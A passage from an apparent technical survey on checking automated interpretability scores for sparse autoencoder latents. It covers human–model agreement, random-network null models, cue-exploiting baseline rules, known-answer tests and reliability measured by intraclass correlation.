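In a smaller test with 40 latents, two people's scores had a correlation of 0.87. This is surprisingly high because each latent had only three to five sets, and at 65% accuracy, a score from four sets has a standard error of 24 percentage points. The correlation was probably high because both people judged the same sets, so an easy set raised both scores. They would probably have agreed less if they had judged different sets. Claude's scores had correlations of 0.86 and 0.69 with these two people's scores, so the result of a validation study can depend on who does the rating.

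Other 2026 papers include small human checks. *From Input to Output* (2026) describes an AI agent that explains what activates a latent and what the latent does, and two people scored the agent's accounts of what latents do. *C²R* (2026) proposes a new way to train SAEs, and three people explained latents and predicted their activations, as a language model had done. The user study in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* used image patches. The intervals below are approximate and treat each latent or image as one data point.

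| Study | Sample | Correlation between people and language model | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | 56 latents | 0.84 | 0.74 to 0.90 |
| *From Input to Output*, first person | 40 latents | 0.81 | 0.67 to 0.89 |
| *From Input to Output*, second person | 40 latents | 0.78 | 0.62 to 0.88 |
| *C²R* | 30 latents | 0.74 | 0.52 to 0.87 |
| *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* | 14 images, 2 latents | 0.62 | 0.13 to 0.87 |

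The last row compares images, so it can't show whether the score ranks latents correctly. The language model and the 16 people whose answers counted tended to do well on the same images. Both also did better on the latent for water than on the one for branches, but two latents are too few to test a ranking.

*C²R* also reports that people and the language model gave the same answer 97.3% of the time. Agreement this high is compatible with a correlation of only 0.74. Each person made 450 predictions, so each disagreed with the model about 12 times. If most latents have nearly perfect scores, that is enough to change their order. The agreement may also be high because most passages are easy.

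In *RouterInterp* (2026), Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde compared human and language-model labels for individual passages. They study mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. Their method explains in words when the router picks a given expert, and a language model tests the explanation on passages. Two people and the language model each labelled 150 passages covering 25 experts. The two people agreed with each other 81% of the time, and people agreed with the language model 86% of the time.

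Lasy and colleagues also report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For the two people, κ was 0.49, which implies that they would have agreed about 62% of the time by chance. For people and the language model, κ was 0.60. The difference is not statistically significant, so the language model agreed with a person about as well as another person did. But people did not agree with each other very well, so this is an easy standard to meet. Six passages per expert are also too few to show whether the scores rank the experts correctly.

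### Agreement between scorer models

Paulo and Belrose compared five language models on the same 56 latents, using 100 sets of passages per latent. They also tried example embedding scores.

| Scorer | Correlation with people | Correlation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.84 | – |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| QwQ 32B | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.77 | 0.88 |
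| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Example embeddings | 0.48 | not listed |

The four larger models agree with each other more than they agree with people. Noise in the human scores could explain this. At 65% accuracy, a score from 15 sets has a standard error of 12 points, compared with 5 points for a score from 100 sets, so the human scores would lower any correlation that involved them. The models could also share mistakes that people don't make, which would produce the same pattern. More human ratings of the same latents would help separate the two explanations, but adding another language model would not.

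Agreement also depends on what the models judge. *From Input to Output* reports scores from DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6-Sol for the same 250 latents. The Spearman correlation between the two models' scores was 0.81 for descriptions of a latent's effect on the output, but only 0.65 for broader accounts of what a latent does. On the broader accounts, the correlations between people and the original system were higher, at 0.81 and 0.78. However, the human check used a stratified sample of 40 latents, which would have raised the correlations if the strata covered the range of scores more evenly than a random sample would.

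In *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o rated the coherence of latents from 1 to 5, and their ratings had a Spearman correlation of 0.74. At that level, the choice of scorer can easily change which latents rank highest. A study that relies on one language model should at least repeat its main comparison with another, although agreement between the two models wouldn't show that people would agree with them.

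### Metrics that failed

Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that most affected a network's answer. *A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models* (Biessmann and Refiano, 2019) tested three ways of making them, using photographs of angry and happy faces. Each test image showed only the pixels that one method ranked as most important, which made up between 5% and 60% of the photograph. Sixty-two people each judged 300 of these images. The automated version of the test gave the same images to the network and measured how well it could still classify them.

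The methods differed clearly in how much they helped people. When 6% to 15% of the pixels were visible, people given guided backpropagation were almost twice as likely as people given plain gradients to give an answer instead of "I don't know". The automated metrics ranked the methods inconsistently and did not reflect how useful the methods were to people.

This case is weak evidence because the network was bad at the task. It classified 59% of the faces correctly, while answering "happiness" every time would have been right for 61%. Its performance on partly hidden faces was therefore unlikely to separate good maps from bad ones. But Nguyen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2021, when they found that automated scores for saliency maps correlated poorly with how well people performed with the maps' help.

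Topic models are a closer parallel, because researchers did validate their automated scores. A topic model sorts the vocabulary of a collection of documents into topics, each represented by a list of typical words. In 2009, Chang and colleagues asked people to find the word that did not belong in such a list, a task that Paulo and Belrose later adapted for latents. Models that predicted new text better did not necessarily have topics that made more sense to people, and some had topics that made less sense.

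Researchers then developed coherence scores, which measure how often a topic's words occur together in a body of text. These scores correlated with human ratings for the topic models of the time, and researchers later used them for neural topic models too. In 2021, Hoyle and colleagues repeated the comparison with human ratings and found that coherence scores could rank one model above another when human raters saw no such difference. The original validation may have been right for the older models, but it did not cover the neural ones. In a 2023 reply, Stammbach and colleagues found that ratings from large language models matched human judgements of topics better than the older scores did, though these ratings also need validating on new models.

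### Why validity may not transfer

The topic-model case shows how a score can be valid within one group of units but misleading for comparing groups, because correlation ignores constant errors. Suppose people would find the intruder 70% of the time in each of two SAE dictionaries, and a language model scores latents 5 points too low in one and 12 points too low in the other. Its correlation with people could be 0.84 within each dictionary, but the scores would still show a 7-point difference that does not exist. Scoring a million latents would only make this false difference look more certain. The language models that Paulo and Belrose tested scored latents lower than people did, and nobody knows whether the gap is the same for every kind of latent.

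A score can also become much less useful when researchers apply it to a narrower range of units. If its correlation with human judgement is 0.80 across all units, the correlation falls to about 0.55 in a group whose automated scores are half as spread out, even if the errors stay the same size. A researcher choosing among units that already score well faces this problem.

A score's errors can also change when it is applied to a different layer or kind of unit. Scores from Klindt and colleagues' program matched human judgements less closely in later layers of the same network. The MIS has been compared with human data only for neurons and channels in nine image networks, so using it on SAE latents assumes that it matches human judgement there too. Latents may make finer distinctions than channels do, and an image-similarity model may not detect them.

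Comparing two automated scores can reveal a problem without human ratings. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* compared its score for written explanations with the monosemanticity score, which measures how similar the images that activate a latent are to each other. Across 27 combinations of SAE, network and dataset, the two scores showed no clear correlation. In one network's final layer, the neurons had a higher average monosemanticity score than the SAE latents (0.060 versus 0.050) but a lower explanation score (0.28 versus 0.35). The two scores can't both be good measures of the same property, and only human ratings could show which to trust.

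### Combining human and automated ratings

Researchers do not have to choose between a small human sample and a large automated one. If they want the average human score for a network, they can have people rate a random sample of units, score every unit automatically, and correct for any difference between the sample and the whole. If H̄ is the average human score in the sample, and M̄ is an average automated score, the estimate is

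H̄(sample) + λ × [M̄(all units) − M̄(sample)]

Suppose people average 0.78 on the sampled units. The average MIS is 0.86 for those units and 0.88 for the whole network, so the sampled units are slightly harder than average. With λ = 0.8, the estimate rises to 0.78 + 0.8 × (0.88 − 0.86) = 0.796.

Statisticians call the automated score a control variate. The best λ is the slope of the line that predicts human scores from automated ones. With that value and automated scores for a very large number of units, the variance of the estimate is

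Var(H) × (1 − r²) / n

where *r* is the correlation between the two scores and *n* is the number of units that people rate. With r = 0.80, the variance is 0.36 times what it would be without the automated scores, so 36 rated units do the work of 100. With r = 0.5, it takes 75. At the earlier estimate of $3.60 per unit, the saving in the first case is from $360 to about $130. The right correlation for this formula is the measured one, since the noise in people's answers also affects their average.

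Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, applies the same idea to many kinds of statistical estimate. For an average, its basic form sets λ to 1, so it takes the average automated score and corrects it by the average error in the human sample. If the human and automated scores have equal variance, this takes 40 units instead of 36 at r = 0.80. At r = 0.5 it saves nothing, and below that the estimate is less precise than one from the human scores alone. Later versions avoid this by estimating λ from the data.

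The figures of 36 and 75 assume ideal conditions. Estimating λ from only 36 units adds about 3% to the variance. If researchers automatically score only 500 units drawn from a much larger number, the variance rises by about 13%. The units that people rate must also be a random sample of the population being studied, and *r* must be the correlation in that population. A correlation of 0.80 from older networks can help researchers plan a study, but they need the new ratings to tell how much the automated score helped.

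This method offers some protection against the failure in topic models. If the automated score is 12 points too low throughout a new dictionary, the correction removes the error. If the score is unrelated to human judgement there, the estimate becomes less precise but not systematically wrong. Comparing two dictionaries this way requires human ratings for both.

For a simple average, though, researchers can save just as many answers by asking about more units, with fewer answers for each. The 36-for-100 figure assumes 30 answers per unit, or 1,080 answers instead of 3,000. Under the assumptions used for the noise ceiling, about 1,050 answers, each about a different unit, would give the same precision without any automated score. Adding the MIS would then reduce the number needed by only another 6%, because single answers are so noisy. This fits the pilot for *Capability ≠ Interpretability*,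 in which the number of features mattered more than the number of repeats.

Automated scores save people more time when each new unit takes long to learn, as in the user study where two latents took 25 minutes. Once raters have learned a latent, it makes sense to ask them many questions about it, which makes their score more precise and can raise its correlation with the automated score.

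## Testing whether a score depends on the network and on the explanation

A score can agree with people's judgments without depending on what the network learned or on the explanation being tested. People can understand a unit in a network that has learned nothing, so a high score does not show that training produced the unit. Researchers use null models, which are controls with nothing learned in them, to measure how high a score would be without training. A language model may also score well with a poor explanation by picking up other clues in the test. To find out how much the explanation contributes, researchers compare the score with what a scorer could get without it.

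### Networks with random weights

Adebayo and colleagues used this kind of control on saliency maps in 2018. They replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, and some methods produced nearly the same maps as before, so those maps could not have been explaining what the network had learned.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran a similar check on SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They used Pythia, a family of language models built for research, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Their SAEs took the residual stream as input, which is the running total to which each layer adds its output. They compared five versions of each model that differ in their weights and embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent tokens when they enter the model).

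| Version | Embeddings | Other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Step 0 | Values before training | Values before training |
| Re-randomised, including embeddings | Random | Random |
| Re-randomised, excluding embeddings | Trained | Random |
| Noise control | A new random vector each time a token appears | Trained |

The re-randomised versions replace the trained weights with random values that have the same mean and variance. Heap and colleagues sampled 100 latents from each SAE. Llama 3.1 70B wrote explanations of the latents and tested them by fuzzing, which involves judging whether marked tokens fit the explanation.

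In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores of the trained version and the three random versions overlapped, while the noise control scored near the 0.5 expected from guessing. Detection scores followed a similar pattern. In the smallest models, the random versions scored lower than the trained one, and the gap narrowed as the models grew. Heap and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated parts of the experiment with ten times as much training text and with dictionaries of different sizes.

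With a sample of 100 latents, the test can miss small differences. If scores vary between latents with a standard deviation of 0.15, the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 0.02, so the test could easily miss a real gap of 0.04. But it can detect large differences, as it did for the noise control and for an SAE that Heap and colleagues trained on only a million tokens, whose scores dropped sharply in later layers.

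Random networks seem to score so well because some of their latents activate on single words. In the random versions of the largest model, one latent activates on "tasks", another on "small" and another on "papers". A person could predict when these latents activate, so high scores are correct under the usual definition. In the trained model, by contrast, one latent activates on "Development" and "Authority" in phrases about economic development.

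A random network can have a latent for "papers" because the word always enters the network as the same vector. Suppose that, as in the SAE formula, the activity **x** in a layer is a sum of a few directions **d**ᵢ with strengths zᵢ. Multiplying by any matrix *W*, including a random one, gives

*W***x** = Σᵢ zᵢ (*W***d**ᵢ)

The multiplication changes the directions but not the strengths zᵢ. If only a few directions were active before it, only a few are active after it, and an SAE can still find them. In the noise control, "papers" enters as a different vector each time, so the SAE has no consistent direction to find.

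Real networks also contain nonlinear steps, so Heap and colleagues passed artificial data through a small random network and trained SAEs on the outputs. The data had 512 features, about five of them active at a time, packed into 256 dimensions. The SAEs could describe the outputs almost as sparsely when the inputs were random noise as when they contained sparse features. Random networks may therefore add sparse structure as well as preserve what is in the text. Heap and colleagues do not settle which effect matters more in language models.

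### Token entropy

Fuzzing scores did not separate the trained and random versions of the largest model, but a simple measure of how many different tokens activate a latent did. If pₜ is the share of a latent's total activation that falls on token *t* in its strongest passages, its token entropy is

H = −Σₜ pₜ ln pₜ

A latent that activates only on the token "papers" has an entropy of 0, while one whose activation is spread evenly over eight tokens has an entropy of ln 8, or about 2.1.

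In the trained models, average entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things. In the random models, it was generally lower and did not rise with depth. The relation between entropy and fuzzing scores also differed. Random networks had latents for single tokens that were easy to explain, but scores fell as latents activated on more tokens. Only the trained network also had latents that activated on many different tokens and still scored well.

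Entropy can't replace the fuzzing score, because the noise control had high entropy throughout but its latents were nearly impossible to explain. It also doesn't directly measure abstractness, as Heap and colleagues acknowledge. The hypothetical latent for "court" in the sporting sense has an entropy of 0, although the network needs context to exclude courts of law. A latent that activates equally on "Security", "security" and "SECURITY" has an entropy of ln 3, or about 1.1, although it could work without any context. Entropy is therefore more useful for comparing whole dictionaries than for choosing latents.

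### Is the metric blind?

These results could mean that fuzzing scores fail to measure what matters. They could also mean that random networks preserve structure already present in text, and that the SAEs and the scores describe this structure correctly.

The evidence favours the second reading of why the scores are high. Scores fell to chance once tokens no longer had consistent embeddings, and the random networks' latents are easy to predict. Results from chess also fit this reading, as Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that this is because a rare word usually has a specific meaning, while a useful idea in chess, such as a knight fork, need not be rare.

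A high average score cannot show that an SAE has found features the network learned, because a random network of the same size may score as high. To make that claim, a researcher has to report how much higher the trained network scores than the random one. The same applies to image networks, because untrained ones also get an MIS above 0.5.

Bricken and colleagues found in 2023 that automated scores did differ between trained and random models. Their models had only one layer, which fits Heap and colleagues' finding that the gap was larger in small models. They also trained their SAEs on a layer's neurons instead of the residual stream. The residual stream carries each token's embedding forward, which probably makes single-token latents easier to find there.

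### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and randomized parts of the SAE instead. An SAE has an encoder, which determines how strongly each latent activates, and a decoder, which holds the latents' directions. In one version, they fixed the decoder at random values. In a "soft-frozen" version, each decoder direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. In a third, they fixed the encoder's directions and trained only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

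The interpretability test had GPT-4o-mini describe each of 200 latents and then judge which of 100 passages activated it. Half of the passages did. In the main comparison, on Gemma 2 2B, the fully trained SAE scored 0.90 on average and the soft-frozen one 0.88 (0.87 in the paper's abstract). These figures come from a single training run.

The small gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because the soft-frozen SAE has a fully trained encoder. The test concerns when a latent activates, which the encoder determines. The decoder is not very random either. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can have a cosine of 0.6 to a feature orthogonal to that starting direction, while two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues also tried cosine limits of 0.9 and 0.95, but they report other measures for those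 limits, not interpretability.

Holding the encoder fixed gives a better null model for this score. With the encoder fixed, only about 30% of the latents scored above 0.7, on a test where guessing gives 0.5. So the score does depend on whether an SAE has learned when its latents should activate. But it is weak evidence of whether their directions match those the network uses, which matters to anyone who wants to change the network's behaviour by amplifying a latent.

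### Random matrices and the tuned lens

Null models also help compare two interpretation methods. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, studied methods that turn a vector inside a language model into a list of tokens. The logit lens, like VocabProj, does this with the model's output matrix. The tuned lens first applies a correction trained for the vector's layer.

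Their automated score measures how similar the listed tokens are to each other. For *k* tokens, where E(Tᵢ) is the embedding of token *i* scaled to length 1, it is

I = (1/k²) Σᵢ Σⱼ E(Tᵢ) · E(Tⱼ)

A list of country names would score higher than a list of unrelated words. Belrose and colleagues applied the score to the weight matrices of a small Pythia model and to random matrices made by shuffling the entries of those weight matrices. The table shows the results for the main output directions of the attention layers, which move information between tokens.

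| | Logit lens | Tuned lens | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real matrices | 0.1164 | 0.1667 | 0.0503 |
| Random matrices | 0.0695 | 0.1157 | 0.0462 |
| Difference | 0.0469 | 0.0510 | 0.0041 |

The tuned lens raises the score by 43%, but about 92% of that increase also appears with random matrices, where there is nothing to interpret. Belrose and colleagues write that the margin over random matrices is consistently larger with the tuned lens, but in their figures it grows for five of the eight kinds of vector they tested and shrinks for three.

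### Rules that ignore the explanation

Comparing a score with a null model's doesn't show whether the scorer used the explanation at all. Chen's mark-counting rule scored 0.969 on Neuronpedia's stored fuzzing tests, while the language models scored 0.838. The rule did better because of how the software places the marks.

In an activating passage, the software marks every token whose activation is at least 30% of the passage's highest. For non-activating passages, it sets the number of marked tokens to the average number of tokens with any activation, rounded up. Weakly active tokens therefore add marks to the non-activating passages but not to the activating ones.

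Suppose a latent has an activation of 10 on one token and 2 on the next in every activating passage. Only the first token exceeds the threshold of 3, so each activating passage gets one mark. Each non-activating passage gets two marks, because two tokens are active in the activating passages. One of the stored tests has this pattern of marks across its twenty activating and five non-activating passages. A rule that answers "no" when it counts two marks and "yes" otherwise gets all 25 right, even if the explanation is blank.

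This rule requires knowing how many marks the non-activating passages have. After seeing the first results, Chen devised a version that doesn't need this information. It answers "yes" when a passage has fewer marks than the most heavily marked passage in the test. On 500 new latents, this version scored 0.902 and the language models scored 0.844. On a small set of tests from a Gemma model, the difference was too uncertain to show which did better.

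The passages contain other cues. Neuronpedia's passages for GPT-2 are 17 tokens long, and 91% of the activating ones have their highest activation on the middle token. A simulator that always predicted activity only on that token would reach an average correlation of 0.73. In a sample of 400 neurons from OpenAI's 2023 study, GPT-4's simulations had an average correlation of 0.16 with the true activations. Predicting activity throughout the first five passages in each file and none in the rest gives a higher average, 0.23, because the files list the strongest passages first. GPT-4 could not have used that order because it did not see it.

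### What happens without the cues

A cue in the data distorts a score only if the scorer uses it. Chen tested for this by comparing activating passages from the same test. Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted passages 24 percentage points less often when the middle token was unmarked, which suggests the model either used the position cue or found those passages harder. For Llama 3.1 70B, the difference was only 4 points and could be due to chance. Neither model seemed to use the number of marks.

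Chen then removed the cues by giving each non-activating passage the marks of an activating passage of the same length. The counting rule's score fell from 0.969 to 0.499, which is chance. Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.861 when Chen reran it on the original passages, and its score changed by only 0.001 when the cues were removed. Its score had not depended on the marks, but nobody could have known that from the score alone.

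Two tests leave open whether the published rankings are sound. For two dictionaries with a published difference of 0.03, removing the cues changed the difference in Llama's scores by 0.004. But Llama's scores had not reproduced the published difference even with the cues present, so this is a limited check. In another test, on 49 latents, Chen found no evidence that the position cue had changed their order. That test also detected no harm from a cue that Chen had planted, though the planted cue had hardly changed the order.

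### A test for evidence

Chen proposes two conditions for treating a score as evidence about an explanation. Let S be the highest score that any rule in a chosen set gets on the same test without using the explanation. Then

score with the real explanation > S

score with a shuffled explanation ≤ S

A shuffled explanation is one that belongs to a different latent. The stored fuzzing scores fail the first condition, since 0.838 is less than 0.969. With matched marks, S is about 0.5 and Llama easily passes this condition.

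The shuffled explanations are needed because Chen's rules use only how a test was constructed, not the words in it. A scorer could beat those rules by guessing from the text which tokens tend to activate latents. Chen trained a small model to predict activations in Neuronpedia's passages. It reached a correlation of 0.526 when given explanations and 0.438, or 83% as much, when trained and tested on the passages alone.

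To see whether a scorer could meet both conditions, Chen cut new passages at random positions, which removed the position cue. The best single position for all latents then gave a correlation of only 0.015. Jev, a commercial model that chooses between fixed answers, scored 0.331 with the real explanations and 0.013 with shuffled ones. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.194 and 0.019. Strictly, Llama fails because its shuffled score is above 0.015. But with 49 latents that difference is too small to be meaningful, so in practice the conditions need a margin of error.

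An inaccurate explanation can still pass this test, because shuffling usually replaces it with one on an unrelated subject, which is easy to outscore. For the invented latent, the broad explanation "the word 'court'" would score far higher than a shuffled one about verbs of movement, even though four out of five of its predictions are wrong. A harder test would swap explanations between latents that activate on similar text.

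An explanation can beat both the rules and the shuffled explanations even if the network has learned nothing. In a random network, for example, the explanation "the word 'papers'" would beat both. Researchers therefore need both kinds of control. Running them on a sample of latents adds little computation compared with scoring a whole dictionary.

### Tests with known answers

Another way to check a score is to use cases where the right explanation is known. In 2023, Schwettmann and colleagues introduced FIND, a benchmark of artificial functions that imitate parts of a network and come with correct descriptions. Language models that could query the functions often described the functions' overall behaviour but missed local details. FIND mainly tests the models that write explanations, but the same functions could also be used to test whether a score ranks the correct description above a faulty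 one, as it should.

For real neurons, researchers can at least control what is in the test images. *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) generates images from an explanation and compares the neuron's activations on them with its activations on ordinary photographs. *LINE* (2026) describes the underlying assumption that the neuron should respond significantly more to the generated images if the explanation is accurate. *CoSy* uses two scores, an AUROC and one based on the difference in average activation.

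This approach doesn't need labelled photographs of every concept, but it can't detect an explanation that is too narrow. Suppose a neuron responds to all pets and the explanation is "dog". Every generated dog activates the neuron, so the explanation scores as well as "pet" would. With the explanation "animal", half of the generated images might show wild animals, and the AUROC would fall to about 0.75 if the photographs never activated the neuron.

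*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) compares metrics using a similar neuron. Given six images, the neuron activates on the three pets (two dogs and a cat) but not on the bear, monkey or flamingo. As before, recall is the fraction of activating images that the explanation covers, and precision is the fraction of images it covers that activate the neuron.

| Explanation | Recall | Precision | IoU |
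|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Recall can't distinguish "pet" from "animal", and precision can't distinguish "pet" from "dog" or "cat". Only IoU, used alone, scores the correct explanation above all the others. This is a problem for the common check of showing people the images that activate a neuron most strongly and asking whether the explanation fits, because that measures only recall.

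Oikarinen and colleagues turned this example into two general tests. The missing labels test removes a random half of a concept's labels to imitate an explanation that is too narrow, and the extra labels test imitates one that is too broad. A reliable metric's score should fall in both tests. Of 18 metrics, five passed both: Pearson correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, F1 (which combines precision and recall) and the area under the precision-recall curve. AUROC and the difference in average activation, the kinds of measure that *CoSy* uses, did not pass both. Correlation also failed when calculated on a mixture of top and random inputs.

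AUROC fails because it barely penalizes false positives when a concept is rare. Suppose a neuron activates on exactly 1,000 of a million images, and an explanation fits those 1,000 and another 1,000 that do not activate the neuron. Half of the explanation's positive predictions are wrong, and its IoU is 0.5. But the extra images are only 0.1% of those that do not activate the neuron, so its AUROC is 0.9995. The broad explanation of the invented latent did well at detection for the same reason.

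Oikarinen and colleagues treat their tests as necessary but not sufficient. A metric can pass both and still give a misleading result if the labels are wrong or the test passages contain cues.

Researchers can also use known answers to test the dictionary instead of the explanation. Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with some features much more common than others. Four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them common ones. The fourth recovered 43%. Good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that an SAE has found the right features. The experiment can't show whether an interpretability score would have revealed the problem, because artificial activations have no text or images for a rater to judge.

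## Testing whether a score repeats

A score that depends on both the network and the explanation can still change when someone repeats the measurement. Researchers who score latents with a language model have to choose a body of text, a set of test passages and a model to write the explanations. If scores change a lot with these choices, two papers can report different scores for equally interpretable latents.

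Van der Ben and colleagues varied these choices one at a time for SAE latents in two language models, Pythia-160M and the multilingual Swiss model Apertus-8B. In each experiment they aimed for about 250 latents that activated in their text, and scored each one on simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity. Each corpus contained 10,000 passages of 32 tokens. They used Google's Gemini Flash for all the scoring.

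| Choice | Versions compared |
|---|---|
| Corpus | The Pile (the mixed text used to train the SAEs), C4 (web pages), Wikipedia, code from GitHub |
| Random draw | Five sets of ten passages, each taken at random from the 100 that activate the latent most |
| Explainer | Gemini Flash, GPT-4o-mini |
| Wording | The original explanation and three paraphrases |

### The intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of variance that is stable, which also set the noise ceiling for human scores. To see how to calculate it, suppose a researcher scores four latents twice, with a different draw each time. The table shows invented scores from the first draw and two possible sets of scores from the second.

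| Latent | First draw | Second draw, steady | Second draw, erratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| D | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

The averages are identical, so they give no sign of a problem. To calculate the ICC, the researcher first estimates the noise. With two draws, the noise variance is the average of d²/2, where *d* is the difference between a latent's two scores. In the steady case every *d* is 0.1, which gives 0.005. The latents' own averages (0.85, 0.75, 0.55 and 0.45) have a variance of 0.0333. Half of the noise variance remains in those averages, and subtracting it leaves 0.0308 for stable differences between latents:

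ICC = 0.0308 / (0.0308 + 0.005) ≈ 0.86

In the erratic case, the noise variance is 0.0275 and the variance from stable differences between latents is only 0.0046, so the ICC is about 0.14. The ICC estimate can be negative if the latents' averages differ by less than noise alone would produce.

Van der Ben and colleagues call an ICC of at least 0.75 good, 0.5 to 0.75 moderate and anything lower poor. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, point out that whether a value is good enough depends on what the measurement is for. It also depends on the sample, because even a precise test will have a low ICC if all the latents are about equally interpretable.

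### Which choices changed the scores

Each cell gives the ICC for Pythia-160M, then for Apertus-8B.

| Choice varied | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Random draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

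Rewording an explanation made little difference to simulation and detection scores. Gemini Flash both wrote and scored the paraphrases, so they might have been unusually easy for it to interpret. But when GPT-4o-mini wrote the paraphrases for Pythia, the ICCs were similar, at 0.80 for simulation and 0.87 for detection. Changing the explainer had a larger effect, although detection scores were still reliable. Changing the passages made every score unreliable.

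Fuzzing had a poor ICC in every experiment, and van der Ben and colleagues advise against relying on it alone. But their average fuzzing scores were only 0.51 to 0.57, compared with 0.5 for guessing, and a test can't rank latents reliably if nearly all of them score close to chance. Language models did much better on the stored fuzzing tests that Chen examined, so the problem may lie in van der Ben and colleagues' version of the task.

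Some of the variation between corpora may be real. A latent that responds to code should be easier to explain from GitHub than from Wikipedia. One Pythia latent got an explanation about bacteria on the Pile and one about computer viruses on GitHub, with simulation scores of 0.87 and 0.79. It probably responds to both kinds of infection, and each corpus shows only one of them.

Variation in a score between draws or paraphrases can't reflect a real difference, because the latent and the corpus stay the same. Changing the explainer is a less clear case, because one model may write a better explanation than another. The better explanation should score higher, even though the latent is no easier to understand.

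Van der Ben and colleagues argue that much of the variation between corpora is noise too, because scores disagree even between the Pile and C4, which both contain general web text. This is plausible, but the experiment mixes the effect of changing the corpus with the effect of drawing new passages. Drawing two samples of passages from each corpus would separate the two effects.

### Draws that shifted every latent

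The average scores for the five draws show a problem that the ICCs hide.

| | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Draw 3 | Draw 4 | Draw 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, Pythia | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.08 | −0.12 |
| Simulation, Apertus | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.09 | −0.13 |
| Purity, Pythia | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Purity, Apertus | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Detection, Pythia | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
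| Detection, Apertus | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Van der Ben and colleagues' description of average scores as stable across most conditions is true of detection, but not of simulation or purity. With 239 Pythia latents, independent sampling should give each average a standard error of about 0.02, yet the simulation average ranges from −0.12 to 0.52. The Apertus averages rise and fall in the same draws, although the network and the latents are different, so something about each draw must have affected all the latents at once. The software may have reused its random seed, so that each draw took passages of the same ranks, in the same order, for every latent.

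The shift also affects the ICC. For draws, van der Ben and colleagues used the one-way ICC, which assumes no draw raises or lowers all the scores together. Liljequist and colleagues show this version is misleading when there is such a shift. In the invented example, subtracting 0.4 from every score in the steady second draw would leave the latents in the same order, but the one-way ICC would fall from 0.86 to −0.12. The consistency ICC, which ignores a shift common to all latents, would be 0.82.

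Van der Ben and colleagues took the negative ICC for simulation to mean that rankings agreed less than chance would predict. Their published averages, standard deviations and ICCs imply consistency ICCs of about 0.12 for Pythia and 0.04 for Apertus on simulation, and about 0.12 for Pythia and 0.01 for Apertus on purity. The rankings therefore agreed no less than chance would predict, but they were still very unreliable.

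One Pythia latent got nearly identical explanations about algebraic equations and variable assignments in all five draws. Its detection score was 0.65 every time, but its simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. Researchers therefore can't tell whether a score is stable by checking whether the explanations stay similar. However, in four of the five draws, the latent's simulation score was within 0.09 of the average for all latents, so much of its movement came from the shift in that average between draws.

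A shortage of examples probably made the scores less repeatable. Each corpus had 320,000 tokens, about a thirtieth of the 10 million that Paulo and colleagues used. In the Pile sample, only 143 of the 258 active Pythia latents had ten or more activating passages. If the software filled the other latents' pools of 100 with passages that barely activated them, ten passages drawn at random would include few useful examples. Scores from a larger sample of text might repeat better.

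### Do the same latents come out on top?

Researchers often use scores to choose which latents to study, so van der Ben and colleagues also compared the lists of highest-scoring latents from each run. They used the Jaccard index, which is the number of latents that two lists share divided by the number on at least one of them. If two top-ten lists share three latents, together they contain 17 different latents, and the index is 3/17, or 0.18.

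If two lists of *k* latents were picked at random from *N*, their index would be about k/(2N − k). With 239 latents and lists of ten, this chance value is 10/468, or 0.021. The lift is the observed index divided by the chance value, so two lists of ten that share three latents have a lift of about 8.

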